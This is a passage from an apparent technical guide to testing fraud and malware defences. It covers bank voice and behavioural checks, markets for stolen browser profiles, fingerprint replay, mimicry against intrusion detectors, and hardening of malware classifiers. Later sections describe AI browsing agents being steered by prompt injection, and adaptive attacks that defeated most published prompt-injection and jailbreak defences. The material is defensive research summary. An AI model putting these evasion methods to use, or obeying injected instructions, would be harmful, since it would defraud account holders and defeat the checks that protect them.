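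Banks have been slower to move away from voice verification. In 2023 a journalist got into his own Lloyds Bank account with an AI-generated copy of his voice (IAPP, *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI generated voice recording*, 2023). In 2024 the American Bankers Association's magazine, ABA Banking Journal, reported that voice had earned a reputation as one of the most vulnerable biometrics. Yet Bank of Ireland announced that it would add voice checks to its phone service, partly to improve fraud protection (Biometric Update, *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*). In February 2026 the fraud-warning blog Scamicide reported that many banks still offered voice verification (*Scam of the day*).

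Amazon recommended that its Voice ID customers move to Pindrop, another supplier of voice biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. The closure of Voice ID therefore does not show that the industry has given up on voice. A bank that switches has to repeat its tests on the new system.

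## Testing behaviour and device checks against imitation of a user

A bank can also check a login using the customer's device and behaviour instead of their face or voice. When someone enters the right password, the security product compares their device, browser, internet address and rough location with the customer's earlier logins. Some products also time keystrokes and track mouse movements. Others continue to compare activity after login with a model of the customer's normal activity.

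None of these signals proves who someone is, because people buy new phones and travel. In risk-based authentication, the product therefore combines the signals into a risk score and asks for a second factor, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, if the score is too high. An attacker who imitates the signals well enough is never asked for the second factor.

### How the signals combine

One way to weigh a signal is by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of genuine logins that show it divided by the share of attacks that do. If a familiar device profile appears in 90% of genuine logins and 1% of attacks, the ratio is 90. Seeing that profile multiplies the bank's estimate of the odds that a login is genuine by 90.

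Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 logins with the correct password, 1,000 of them from attackers, and asks for a code whenever the device is unfamiliar. It challenges 99,900 customers and 990 attackers, and the other 10 attackers get in with the password alone. If attackers have the customer's stolen device profile in 90% of attacks, 900 get in, and the bank still challenges 99,900 customers. The ratio of the share of attackers challenged to the share of customers challenged falls from 9.9 to 1, so the check works no better than challenging a random tenth of all logins.

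A second signal helps only if it fails separately from the first. If the customer's home city appears in 95% of genuine logins and 5% of attacks, its ratio is 19, and multiplying that by the device profile's ratio of 90 gives 1,710. But attackers who have the device profile may also use a proxy in the victim's city. If all of them do, 1% of attacks show both signals, and the true combined ratio is about 86. As with a speaker check and a spoofing detector, the tester has to count the attacks that pass both.

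Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, studied a scoring method that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn appear to have used in some form. It works in the opposite direction, so a higher score means more risk:

risk = [p(value₁) / p(value₁ | user)] × [p(value₂) / p(value₂ | user)] × … × [p(user | attack) / p(user | genuine)]

Each value is a feature of the login, such as the browser version. In every fraction but the last, the top is the value's share of all logins to the service, and the bottom is its share of this user's logins. The last fraction raises the score for users whom attackers target more often than their share of logins would suggest.

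This method uses the whole population of logins as a stand-in for attackers, so matching a rare feature lowers the risk score more than matching a common one. If a customer uses the same browser version in 90% of their logins, and 30% of all logins have that version, the feature multiplies the risk by 0.33. If only 0.1% of all logins have it, the multiplier is 0.001. An unusual device protects its owner well against strangers, but an attacker with a stolen copy of it gets a lower risk score than one with a stolen copy of a common device.

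### What a risk score catches

Wiefling and colleagues tested the method on a year of logins to a service run by Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. The data covered 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts. The researchers simulated attackers who already had the password, set the threshold to stop a chosen share of them, and counted how often genuine users would have faced a challenge.

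Naive attackers logged in from anywhere in the world. Targeted attackers used addresses in the victim's country and popular browsers. To represent the strongest attackers, the researchers replayed 87 real account takeovers that Telenor's security team had detected. The table gives the median for users with 12 earlier logins.

| Attacker | Share stopped | Genuine user challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99% | Every 6 logins |
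| Targeted | 99% | Every 4 logins |
| Real takeovers | 78% (68 of 87) | Every 6 logins |
| Real takeovers | 90% (78 of 87) | Every login |

To stop nine in ten of the real takeovers, the product would have to ask for a second factor every time, which would make the score pointless. The 78% may be too high, since the 87 cases leave out any takeovers that nobody noticed. The 99% for targeted attackers is weak evidence about stolen profiles, because those attackers used common addresses and browsers rather than a particular victim's.

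Most customers also have less history than assumed in the table. The median Telenor user logged in twice during the year. At a threshold that stopped 99% of targeted attackers, people who logged in once a week or less faced a challenge at almost every login.

*What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), an earlier study of 780 users, found that small adjustments to settings could greatly change both security and convenience.

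### Markets for stolen profiles

In *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, Campobasso and Allodi (2020) describe a business that supplies what an attacker needs to defeat a risk score. They got into an invitation-only Russian market that offered profiles of about 262,000 people. Malware on each victim's computer collected passwords, cookies and browser details, and the market's operators said they kept the profiles up to date. Buyers also received a browser extension that reproduced the victim's browser, and could send their traffic through a proxy near the victim.

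Profiles cost $7.83 on average, with prices ranging from $0.70 to $96. In a sample of 13,512 profiles, the average profile contained 31 sets of stolen logins or form data. At the average price, the fraud group from the earlier examples could buy 200 profiles for less than $1,600.

Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how often a profile gets past a real login check. The market had only about six fingerprints taken directly from victims' devices for every 100 profiles. For profiles without one, it offered to generate a fingerprint from other stolen data, but these generated fingerprints may have been less accurate.

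The best-known market of this kind, Genesis Market, had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers since 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In April 2023, police in 17 countries acted against it and arrested 119 people (Europol's *Takedown of notorious hacker marketplace selling your identity to criminals*, 2023). The operators still advertised the business for sale that June, and later claimed to have found a buyer (The Record's *Genesis Market sold to anonymous buyer despite FBI disruption*).

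The trade has continued elsewhere. In March 2026 police seized LeakBase, a forum with more than 142,000 members that specialised in data from infected computers, but it returned at a new address within days, according to The Hacker News' *FBI and Europol Seize LeakBase Forum Used to Trade Stolen Credentials* (2026). Help Net Security's *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (2026) reports that by November another market was selling such data from $0.25, with AI-written descriptions of the victims that buyers could search in plain language, and that some of the computers had been infected within the previous 24 hours. One listing offered a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, probably from the front desk, for $10.

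The security company Hudson Rock, which found this market, matched several listings to real infections but did not verify the operator's claim to hold tens of millions of records. The records contain passwords, cookies and autofill data, which is less than the full package Campobasso and Allodi described. Still, a tester should assume an attacker can buy a recent password and cookies for a few dollars.

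A stolen session cookie can be worse than a copied device, because it marks the attacker's browser as already logged in and may let the attacker skip the login check altogether. Passkeys and device-bound sessions, covered in a later section, are meant to make stolen data less useful.

### Copying a browser's fingerprint

Attackers can also collect a device profile without malware. A website can run code that reads a visitor's fonts and screen size, or draws a hidden image whose pixels differ slightly between devices. Together these details form a browser fingerprint. A phishing page can run the same code as the bank's page and get the same values.

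Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested imitation of a user's device on their own accounts in *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*. One laptop played the victim and visited a mock phishing page. A second laptop, with a different operating system and browser, then returned the victim's values when the real site requested a fingerprint. Of the 300 popular sites they examined, only 16 used fingerprints to recognise a device, while the others relied on cookies. The 16 included two of the four banks in the sample and four of the eight tax services.

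Fourteen of the 16 sites normally asked for a second factor on a new device. The attack avoided this request at nine of them, and whether it succeeded depended entirely on how each site treated the internet address.

| Address check | Services | Second factor avoided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Accepted an address the attacker wrote into the request | 3 | 3 |
| Any address in the victim's city | 1 | 1 |
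| Only addresses the account had used before | 5 | 0 |

The strict check is a problem for the many customers whose addresses change often. It could also fail against malware that relays the attacker's traffic through the victim's computer. But it was the only defence that worked against a phishing attacker without such malware.

Real phishers were already collecting some of this information. In the newest of three data sets, which ended in April 2021, 74 of the 330 phishing sites aimed at one vulnerable bank gathered everything needed to copy a customer's device. The share across all three data sets was 8%.

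Lin and colleagues repeated their tests for six months and found that the checks changed. One company at first accepted stolen cookies only from an address the victim had used, but it later removed that check and the cookies worked from anywhere. Repeating the test after such a change takes only two devices and a volunteer's account. The tester can add the password, fingerprint, city, address and cookies one at a time to see which one lets them log in without the second factor.

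### Forged typing and mouse movements

A typing check measures how long each key stays down and the time between keys. A mouse check measures features such as the pointer's speed and the curve of its path. Someone watching a person type can't measure the key timings, but malware that records keystrokes can record them. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) concludes that typing rhythm is easy to copy this way if the product checks nothing else, and that typing checks are not secure enough against attackers like the profile markets.

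Attackers can imitate a user's typing without replaying an exact recording. *Conditional Generative Adversarial Network for keystroke presentation attack* (2022) trained a neural network to generate typing in a victim's style and tested the forgeries against TypeNet, a model that verifies people by their typing. TypeNet matched the forgeries to the victim's real typing with 94.5% accuracy in one condition and 95.0% in the other. It matched the forgeries to each other about as accurately, so it could hardly tell real from fake. It also separated the forgeries from other people's typing with at least 95.5% accuracy, which suggests that they resembled this victim rather than people in general. A product with a stricter threshold might accept fewer forgeries.

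*Adversarial Attacks on Remote User Authentication Using Behavioural Mouse Dynamics* (2019) assumed an attacker who had recordings of the victim's mouse movements but no access to the verification model or its outputs. The researchers generated movements from the victim's statistics, trained a model to imitate the victim, and used a substitute for the verification model. All three approaches could evade the real model. *Mouse Dynamics Behavioral Biometrics* (2022), a survey, describes another attack that rearranges pieces of the victim's genuine input into new sessions. Training the verification model on examples of this attack worked well against it.

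All these attacks depend on recordings of the victim, so a tester should measure how the share of forgeries accepted rises with the amount recorded. A phishing page may capture the victim typing one password, or nothing useful if a password manager fills it in. Malware may record for weeks. If forgeries pass only when the attacker has at least an hour of recorded typing, the check still helps against phishing, but the bank shouldn't rely on it against an infected computer.

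### Hiding inside normal activity

An attacker who gets past the login still has to avoid looking unusual. Suppose an employee opens 50 files a day and the product raises an alert at 150. An intruder using the account can take another 99 files a day without an alert, so the limit slows the theft of 10,000 files to 102 days but doesn't prevent it. If the model keeps learning from the account, it may also add the thefts to its baseline of normal activity, so the tester should run this attack slowly as well as quickly.

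Researchers call this kind of imitation mimicry. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) described it, and recent work such as *Kairos* (2023) still cites the paper. Detectors of that period learned which sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, were normal. An attacker could add calls that had no effect until the malicious sequence resembled a normal one.

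Many newer detectors use provenance graphs, which record what each process started, read or wrote. The extra context makes it harder to disguise an attack, but a detector still has to summarise the graph. For example, if 20 of the 100 actions in part of a graph are suspicious, a detector that averages over them calculates a suspicious share of 20%. An attacker can lower that share to 4% by adding 400 harmless file reads, without removing any of the suspicious actions.

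Goyal, Han and colleagues developed such an attack in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). According to *ProvAgent* (2026), it inserts harmless structures around the malicious activity, and several detectors, including StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector, were highly vulnerable to it. *Marlin* (2024) describes a later attack, ProvNinja, which uses chains of steps designed to make an attack less conspicuous. Attackers can also evade fixed rules. *SoK* (2026), a review of intrusion detection on individual computers, cites an analysis in which small changes to commands or process details evaded many public detection rules.

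Recent detectors have resisted the 2023 attack better. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) tested a detector that examines individual processes and files. Adding 1,000 to 5,000 harmless connections reduced its performance only modestly and did not hide the malicious activity. ProvAgent learns what each kind of program normally does, so harmless actions that are unusual for a program make that program look more suspicious. Its detection stayed stable on the one data set tested.

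Both teams reused an attack developed against earlier detectors, so neither result shows that mimicry is solved. An attacker who knew about ProvAgent would choose camouflage that suits the program being imitated. A tester should do the same, then separately try deleting or back-dating records. Mimicry leaves the records accurate, but tampering with them can mislead even a detector that mimicry cannot fool.

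### AI agents that browse for people

AI browsing agents, which book flights or fill in forms on a user's behalf, make behaviour harder to interpret. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes them as more uniform than human visitors and as leaving traces of the automation software that controls the browser.

The most detailed test is in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026). The researchers built a decoy website and recorded seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, and 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the agents from one another and from humans.

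The agents behaved very differently from people. Some agents pasted whole blocks of text, and others typed with only a few milliseconds between keys. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each button, while people's moved across the page. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that is 1 when the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Evidence | Same tasks as in training | A new task |
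|---|---|---|
| Browser profile | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 to 0.97 |

The results for new tasks are more relevant to a bank, whose pages will differ from the decoy site. Even the combined scores may be too high. The agents that run locally used a few test machines throughout, while the students used their own, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the machines. But it may sometimes have confused one agent with another, which matters less to a bank than mistaking an agent for a person.

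None of the agents was set up to avoid detection. An attacker could add human-like pauses and pointer movements, perhaps copied from recordings of the victim. A bank that tests its checks only against standard agents would not learn whether they detect this kind of imitation.

Cloudflare's free blocking tools, tested on the same site, fully stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Agents can prove their identity by signing their requests cryptographically, but signing is voluntary and four of the seven didn't sign theirs.

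A signature also identifies only the agent, but the bank mainly needs to know who authorised it. An agent running on the customer's laptop has the right device, address and cookies, but types and moves the mouse like a machine. A bank using a risk score may accept the device but reject the behaviour, even though the customer asked for the payment. The same agent could also be acting on a prompt injection from a malicious page, and then the payment would be fraudulent even though every identity signal was genuine.

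As more customers use agents, automation becomes weaker evidence of an attack. If agents carry out 1% of genuine sessions and 50% of attacks, the likelihood ratio (genuine to attack) is 0.02, and blocking agents makes sense. If the genuine share rises to 30%, the ratio becomes 0.6, and blocking agents would stop half the attacks but also 30% of genuine sessions. A tester should therefore include sessions in which volunteers let an agent act for them, and count how many the product blocks.

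## Hardening the model itself

Once a tester has found attacks that work, engineers can try to change the model so that fewer of them succeed. Researchers have tried the widest range of methods on malware detectors, so the email filter is the main example here. The owner of an LLM analyst often buys the model ready-made, and so has to rely on other measures, such as the prompt-level defences described earlier.

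### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, engineers attack the model while they train it and teach it the correct answer for each altered file. Researchers usually write the goal as:

min_φ E [ max_{x′ in Δ(x)} L(f_φ(x′), y) ]

Here x is a training file, y its correct label, φ the model's parameters and Δ(x) the set of altered versions an attacker could make. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the training files. The inner maximum finds the altered version of each file with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on those versions.

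Suppose an attacker can alter a malicious file in three ways, and the model scores the altered versions 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The inner step picks the version that scored 0.3, and the outer step adjusts the model to raise that score. The adjustment may lower another version's score, so engineers have to repeat both steps.

The result depends heavily on what Δ(x) contains. Changing the features directly is fast but often unrealistic, because the changed features may not match any real program. Changing real files is slow.

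In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) compared training on realistic attacks with training on unrealistic feature changes for Android malware, and neither was always better. Training a neural network against the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which copies code from harmless apps, added 63.6% robustness against that attack but 0.3% against EvadeDroid, another attack that modifies real apps. Training on unrealistic feature changes added 59.3% and 48.4%, respectively.

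This is probably because an attack on real files can keep reusing the same few harmless-looking features, so the model learns to discount only those. Unrealistic changes may cover more of the features the next attacker will use.

Training on unrealistic changes can also teach the model to treat harmless regions as malicious. On a smaller feature set, a simple linear model had an F1 score of 71.3% on unaltered apps. Training on one kind of unrealistic change cut this to 51.8%, while training on the code-copying attack left it at 70.9%. The neural network's score stayed within about 1.5 points of its original 82.8% in all these tests.

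Adversarial training can make a model weaker against attacks it didn't train on, as Cortellazzi, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Train your Antivirus*. They recommend training on the full range of changes that the threat model allows in real files, and possibly on nothing else.

### Why one round is not enough

Some engineers attack the finished model once, add the files that evade it to the training data and retrain. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a two-level optimisation, in which attacker and defender keep responding to each other. The comparison used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and three families of Windows malware. The table gives the share of malicious files that evaded the model.

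| Malware family | No hardening | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

For DCRat, the attacker found 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds before the attack stopped working. A single round covered only a small part of what the attacker could do.

The near-zero results probably overstate the protection. The experiment used only 500 files per family, half of them harmless, and judging by the percentages, each test included about 50 malicious files. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 6%. The training and test files also came from the same attack program.

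*REPLICANT*, from August 2026, tested how far such protection extends by hardening seven Android detectors over 15 rounds. Each round involved training a new attacking model with full access to the detector and adding every evasive app it found to that detector's training data. Afterwards, a newly trained attacker of the same kind succeeded 9.9% of the time on average, and the code-copying attack, which the detectors had not trained on, succeeded 16.3% of the time. One detector still missed 51.2% of the apps altered by the code-copying attack.

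When the researchers instead hardened the detectors against the code-copying attack, that attack still succeeded 35.6% of the time, and the learned attack succeeded 62.4% of the time. The code-copying attack kept choosing similar changes, whereas the learned attacker tried many ways to evade detection during its training and so gave the detectors more varied examples.

Hardening lowered the detectors' average F1 score on ordinary apps in the first month after training from 80.4% to 74.8%. Over three years without retraining, however, the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, perhaps because the altered apps resembled some later malware.

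The protection nearly disappeared when the attacker could make changes that the training had not covered. In a separate test, the researchers hardened the detectors using half of the available pieces of harmless code. The learned attacker succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to the same half and 91.3% of the time with the full set. A supplier that reports a low evasion rate should therefore also list the changes its training covered.

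Routine updates can undo the hardening too. The researchers retrained hardened detectors each month on 400 newly labelled apps, without adding attacked versions of the new malware. The average success rate of an attacker that never adapted to the updates rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When they included attacked versions at each update, the rate stayed at 0.6%, with almost no loss of performance on ordinary apps. The 0.6% shows how well the old protection lasted, but not how well the detectors would resist a new attack.

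In *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) report that adversarial training takes 8 to 12 times as long as ordinary training. They put its cost at $1,334 a day for a service that scans a million files. That is ten times the price of running one graphics processor all day, so they appear to have counted slower training as a daily scanning cost. An adversarially trained model normally scans files as fast as an ordinary one, and the extra cost arises only when the supplier retrains it.

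### Limits of real files as training data

Modifying real malware doesn't always produce enough useful training files. *Phantomware*, from October 2026, argues that when a detector flags every working variant of a program, modifying that program produces no evasive files to train on. Even if evasive variants exist, no fixed number of attempts guarantees finding one.

This objection is weaker for a company hardening an existing filter. If no variant of a file can evade the filter, the company doesn't need to train the filter further on that file. The objection matters more for a new malware family, when the company has only a few samples and wants to prepare for later versions.

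The study tested that case with five samples and ten later samples from each of 57 families. Eleven attacks together produced between 2 and 155 evasive files per family. Training on more of these files did not always improve detection. The original detector caught one of the ten later samples from a family called Vflooder. Training on five files from one attack raised this to ten, while training on 49 files from another raised it to only four. The five files differed more from the original malware than the 49 did.

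Phantomware avoids modifying files. It takes the detector's internal representation of a harmless program, a list of 128 numbers, and moves it part of the way towards the malware family:

synthetic example = harmless example + α × direction towards the malware

The method picks α at random from 0.1 to 1 and labels the result malicious. Preparing the examples for one family took about six minutes, compared with 655 minutes for all 11 attacks.

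Across the 57 families, detection of later samples rose from 89% to 98%, but false alarms rose from under 1% to between 1% and 8%. At the company that receives a million attachments a day, that would mean roughly 10,000 to 80,000 false alarms a day. Some of the extra detection may come from the model flagging more files of every kind. Training on the files from all 11 attacks gave similar detection in all but five families and also raised false alarms.

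The Phantomware model caught 96% of malware that attackers had modified to evade the original detector. These samples were a transfer attack, and the test included no attacks designed against the new model.

### Certified robustness by voting

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against changes that the engineers didn't try. Certified robustness provides a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the verdict on a particular file.

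In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) get this proof by dividing a file into pieces of equal size. A model classifies each piece separately, and the file gets the majority label, with a tie counting as malicious.

Suppose a file has 100 pieces, of which 80 vote malicious and 20 benign. If an attacker changes bytes in only 3 pieces, at most 3 votes can switch, which leaves at least 77 to 23. The verdict stands whatever the attacker writes there. It would survive changes to as many as 30 pieces, because the vote could then be no worse than a tie. In general, the guarantee against overwriting holds when:

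malicious votes ≥ benign votes + 2 × pieces changed

The 2 is needed because each switched vote takes one from the malicious side and adds one to the benign side. If the pieces are 512 bytes long, changing 1,000 consecutive bytes can affect at most three of them.

Appending content to a file doesn't change any existing votes, except possibly that of a partly filled last piece. The attacker can only add benign votes, so overturning the original vote of 80 malicious to 20 benign would take 61 new benign pieces.

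Inserting content elsewhere is harder to handle. If an attacker inserts one byte near the start, every later piece begins one byte earlier in the original content, so all 100 pieces may contain different bytes and the simple guarantee no longer applies. Gibert and colleagues reduce this problem by padding the header and each section of the program until its length is a whole number of pieces. Content inserted between sections then leaves the other sections' pieces unchanged, but an insertion in the middle of a section can still shift the rest of that section.

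The table gives the share of test files that one of their models, using 512-byte pieces, classified correctly with a guarantee. It gives the size of the change as a percentage of the original file's size.

| Size of change | Content overwritten | Content inserted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.36% | 95.83% |
| 10% | 93.49% | 94.94% |
| 20% | 88.21% | 93.68% |
| 40% | 62.49% | 88.49% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.57% |
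| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantee comes with somewhat lower accuracy. This model classified 96.06% of unmodified files correctly, compared with 96.96% for the same design without voting. Another design's accuracy fell from 98.69% to 96.24%. The files were all 1 megabyte or smaller, and larger ones would need more computing power.

In an actual attack that added or changed 10,000 bytes, the voting model detected 95.8% of 500 malicious files, and the undefended model detected 85.0%. Another defence, which deletes random bytes and votes over the results, detected 73.8%, although it had done better than both on unmodified malware.

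A malware author can often exceed the certificate's limits. Victims rarely notice that a program has doubled in size, and an author who compresses or encrypts the program can change nearly every piece. Small changes can also break the guarantee if they are spread out. In the example with 80 malicious votes, changing one byte in each of 31 pieces could be enough. A certificate also doesn't establish that the verdict is correct. The model can wrongly classify a malicious file as benign by a large majority of votes, which gives the wrong verdict a strong certificate.

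Some certificates cover changes to the features extracted from a file rather than to the file itself, and one edit to a file can alter many features at once. To produce such a certificate, *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) divides 2,381 features into groups, removes a random fifth of the groups, adds noise to some of the remaining features and repeats this 50 times. The model classifies each version, and the results are counted as votes. The certificate is also statistical, because the 50 random versions are only a sample. If the model classifies 45 of them as malicious, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all possible versions it would classify as malicious runs from about 79% to 96%. A buyer should ask how many bytes an attacker would have to change in a real file to exceed the certificate's limit.

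### Models whose score cannot fall

Another approach, using a monotonic model, doesn't assume a limit on how much an attacker adds. In such a model, increasing a feature's value never lowers the score. In the earlier Android detector example, a malicious app scored 1.2, and adding a harmless-looking feature reduced the score by 0.5. A monotonic model can't have that negative weight, so adding the feature leaves the score at 1.2 or higher.

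The guarantee also requires features that the attacker can only increase. A count of suspicious functions meets this requirement if the attacker can't remove any, but a proportion doesn't. If one suspicious character, repeated, makes up half of a file's text, doubling the file's length with other text reduces that share to a quarter.

Monotonic models lose useful evidence, because nothing in a file can count in its favour. Gibert and colleagues also report a flaw in a version that scores "benign" and "malicious" separately: added content can still raise the benign score.

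*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) tests these ideas on Windows malware. It uses 40 features that are hard to change without the malware's source code, such as the number of sections and of certain imported functions. It compares these with the much larger EMBER feature set.

They also built ERDALT, a framework that learns safer features from examples of attacks. For instance, if an attacker replaces one function with an equivalent, the count of the first falls by one and the count of the second rises by one. ERDALT can add the two counts, so the replacement doesn't change the total. A monotonic neural network makes the decision from these combined features. If the training examples include every effect an attacker's changes can have, the score provably cannot fall, however many changes the attacker makes.

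The researchers ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that each model had detected. The middle column gives the chance that a model scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one.

| Model | Malicious file ranked higher | Files that resisted every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, EMBER features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, EMBER features | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotonic boosted trees, 40 features | 76.2% | 100% |
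| Random forest, 40 features | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| Random forest, EMBER without fragile features | 95.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Making the model monotonic gave no protection when it used features that attackers could lower. With features they could not lower, the monotonic model had a full guarantee but ranked files much less accurately. The best compromise was an ordinary random forest trained without any EMBER feature that the example attacks had lowered. It has no general guarantee, but it resisted all eight attacks and scored only about one percentage point lower than a random forest that used all the features (96.2%).

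These results depend on a limited set of attacks. Each attack had 60 seconds per file, and ERDALT learned from 1,033 attacked examples, which can't cover every change. A malware author with the source code could also remove imports that Gimenez and colleagues treated as fixed. The ranking figures don't show how much malware each model would catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to only about five of the 4,611 harmless files in the test.

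Gimenez and colleagues also prove that any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic model with suitable features. But the robust detector's own score could serve as the feature, so the proof doesn't show engineers how to find good features.

Restricted designs for Android malware detectors have not held up well against newer attacks. *REPLICANT* tested its attack on SecSVM, a linear model built to resist evasion, and RAMDA, which was also designed to be robust. With a closely matched substitute model, the attack evaded SecSVM 98.2% of the time and RAMDA 99.9%, using at most 20 queries per app.

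### Ensembles, randomness and secrecy

An ensemble combines several models, so an attacker has to mislead enough of them to change the result. An ensemble gives little protection if the same change misleads most of its models. In the same *REPLICANT* test, the attack evaded a random forest 93.3% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a single linear model. But after adversarial training, the learned attack evaded the random forest only 1.9% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven detectors.

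Randomness makes it harder for an attacker to learn from each response, but it may also let a blocked file through on a later try.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi use randomness to decide which files need extra checks. Their model makes ten predictions for each file, with different parts of the model switched off each time. If the predictions vary, the product rounds the file's features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second model. Scanning took 1.76 times as much computing as with no defence, compared with 4 to 22 times for the voting methods they reviewed. Attacks succeeded 34.4% of the time, compared with 28.6% for adversarial training. But those attacks changed features rather than working files, and an attacker could avoid the extra checks by making the first model confidently wrong.

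Keeping the model's parameters secret forces an attacker to use a substitute model or to query the product. In *REPLICANT*, the attack succeeded 96.6% of the time, with an average of 3.6 queries, when the substitute had the same design and features as the target but different training data. When the design, features and training period all differed, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time and needed an average of 8.5 queries. Secrecy therefore made the attack slower and somewhat less reliable, but most apps still evaded detection.

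Secrecy gave more protection when the attacker couldn't adjust to the target's answers. Apps that the attacker had tuned only against a substitute model evaded the real detector 43.3% of the time across all settings, compared with 78.8% when the attacker could query the detector. Secrecy is therefore most useful together with a strict limit on queries. It stops working when someone leaks the model, buys a copy that allows unlimited tests, or gathers enough answers to build a good substitute. The secret key that protects Gmail's file-type model has the same weakness.

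### Comparing hardened products

| Method | What it offers | Main cost | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated adversarial training | Strong resistance to attacks like those in training | Longer training, often lower accuracy | New kinds of changes, careless updates |
| Voting over pieces | Proof against changes up to a stated size | More computing per file, slightly lower accuracy | Large or scattered changes |
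| Monotonic model | Proof against additions of any size | Possibly a large loss of accuracy | Removing or replacing evidence |
| Features that are costly to change | Good resistance with a modest loss of accuracy | Expert review as attacks change | Attackers who have the source code |
| Ensembles or randomness | Some extra work for the attacker | More computing per file | Changes that mislead most models, repeated tries |
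| Secret parameters | Fewer successes without queries | Controls on access and leaks | A private copy or a good substitute |

For an email filter, removing fragile features is a sensible first step because it takes little work and doesn't slow scanning. Repeated adversarial training can then cover the changes an attacker can still make. Certified voting is worth its extra overhead mainly when the product can also limit how much an attacker changes, for example by rejecting files above a certain size.

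A buyer should ask for the detection rate on ordinary malware and the success rate of attacks, both before and after hardening and at the same false-alarm rate. Suppose hardening lowers ordinary detection from 99% to 97% but cuts the success of evasion attacks from 80% to 20%. If the company receives 1,000 malicious files a day and m of them are built to evade the filter, hardening reduces the number of missed files when:

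0.60 × m > 0.02 × (1,000 − m)

This is true when m is at least 33. With fewer evasive files, the hardened filter misses more malware overall, but it may still be the better choice if a targeted attack would do far more damage than ordinary malware.

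## Checking whether a defence works

A hardened filter may stop every attack its engineers tried, but an attacker needs only one that they missed. Known attacks are an especially weak test, because engineers have often designed the defence to stop them or trained the model on them. A serious test therefore includes an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on several prompt-injection defences for a small language model. The strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. Changing the set of fixed attacks can also change the result. *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.

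### The record of broken defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. They got past six of these completely and the seventh partially. To do this, they used approximate gradients, or averaged gradients over many random draws when the defence was random.

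One of the seven defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros, a step with no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had kept 80% accuracy under its designers' own attack. Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients using a smooth approximation of the conversion, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept about 50%, so adding the conversion had made the model easier to attack.

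Designers then began to run adaptive tests, but these were often poor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 newer defences, almost all of which came with an adaptive evaluation. Many designers had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without changing it to suit their own defence.

The same thing happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search 96%.

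Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selection of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Although this compares a crowd with one program, it is a good reason to include people in a test.

Attackers in the study had plenty of computing power because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. The study doesn't show how much effort an attack would take, so a tester still has to estimate that and compare it with the resources the attacker has in the threat model.

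### Designing an adaptive attack

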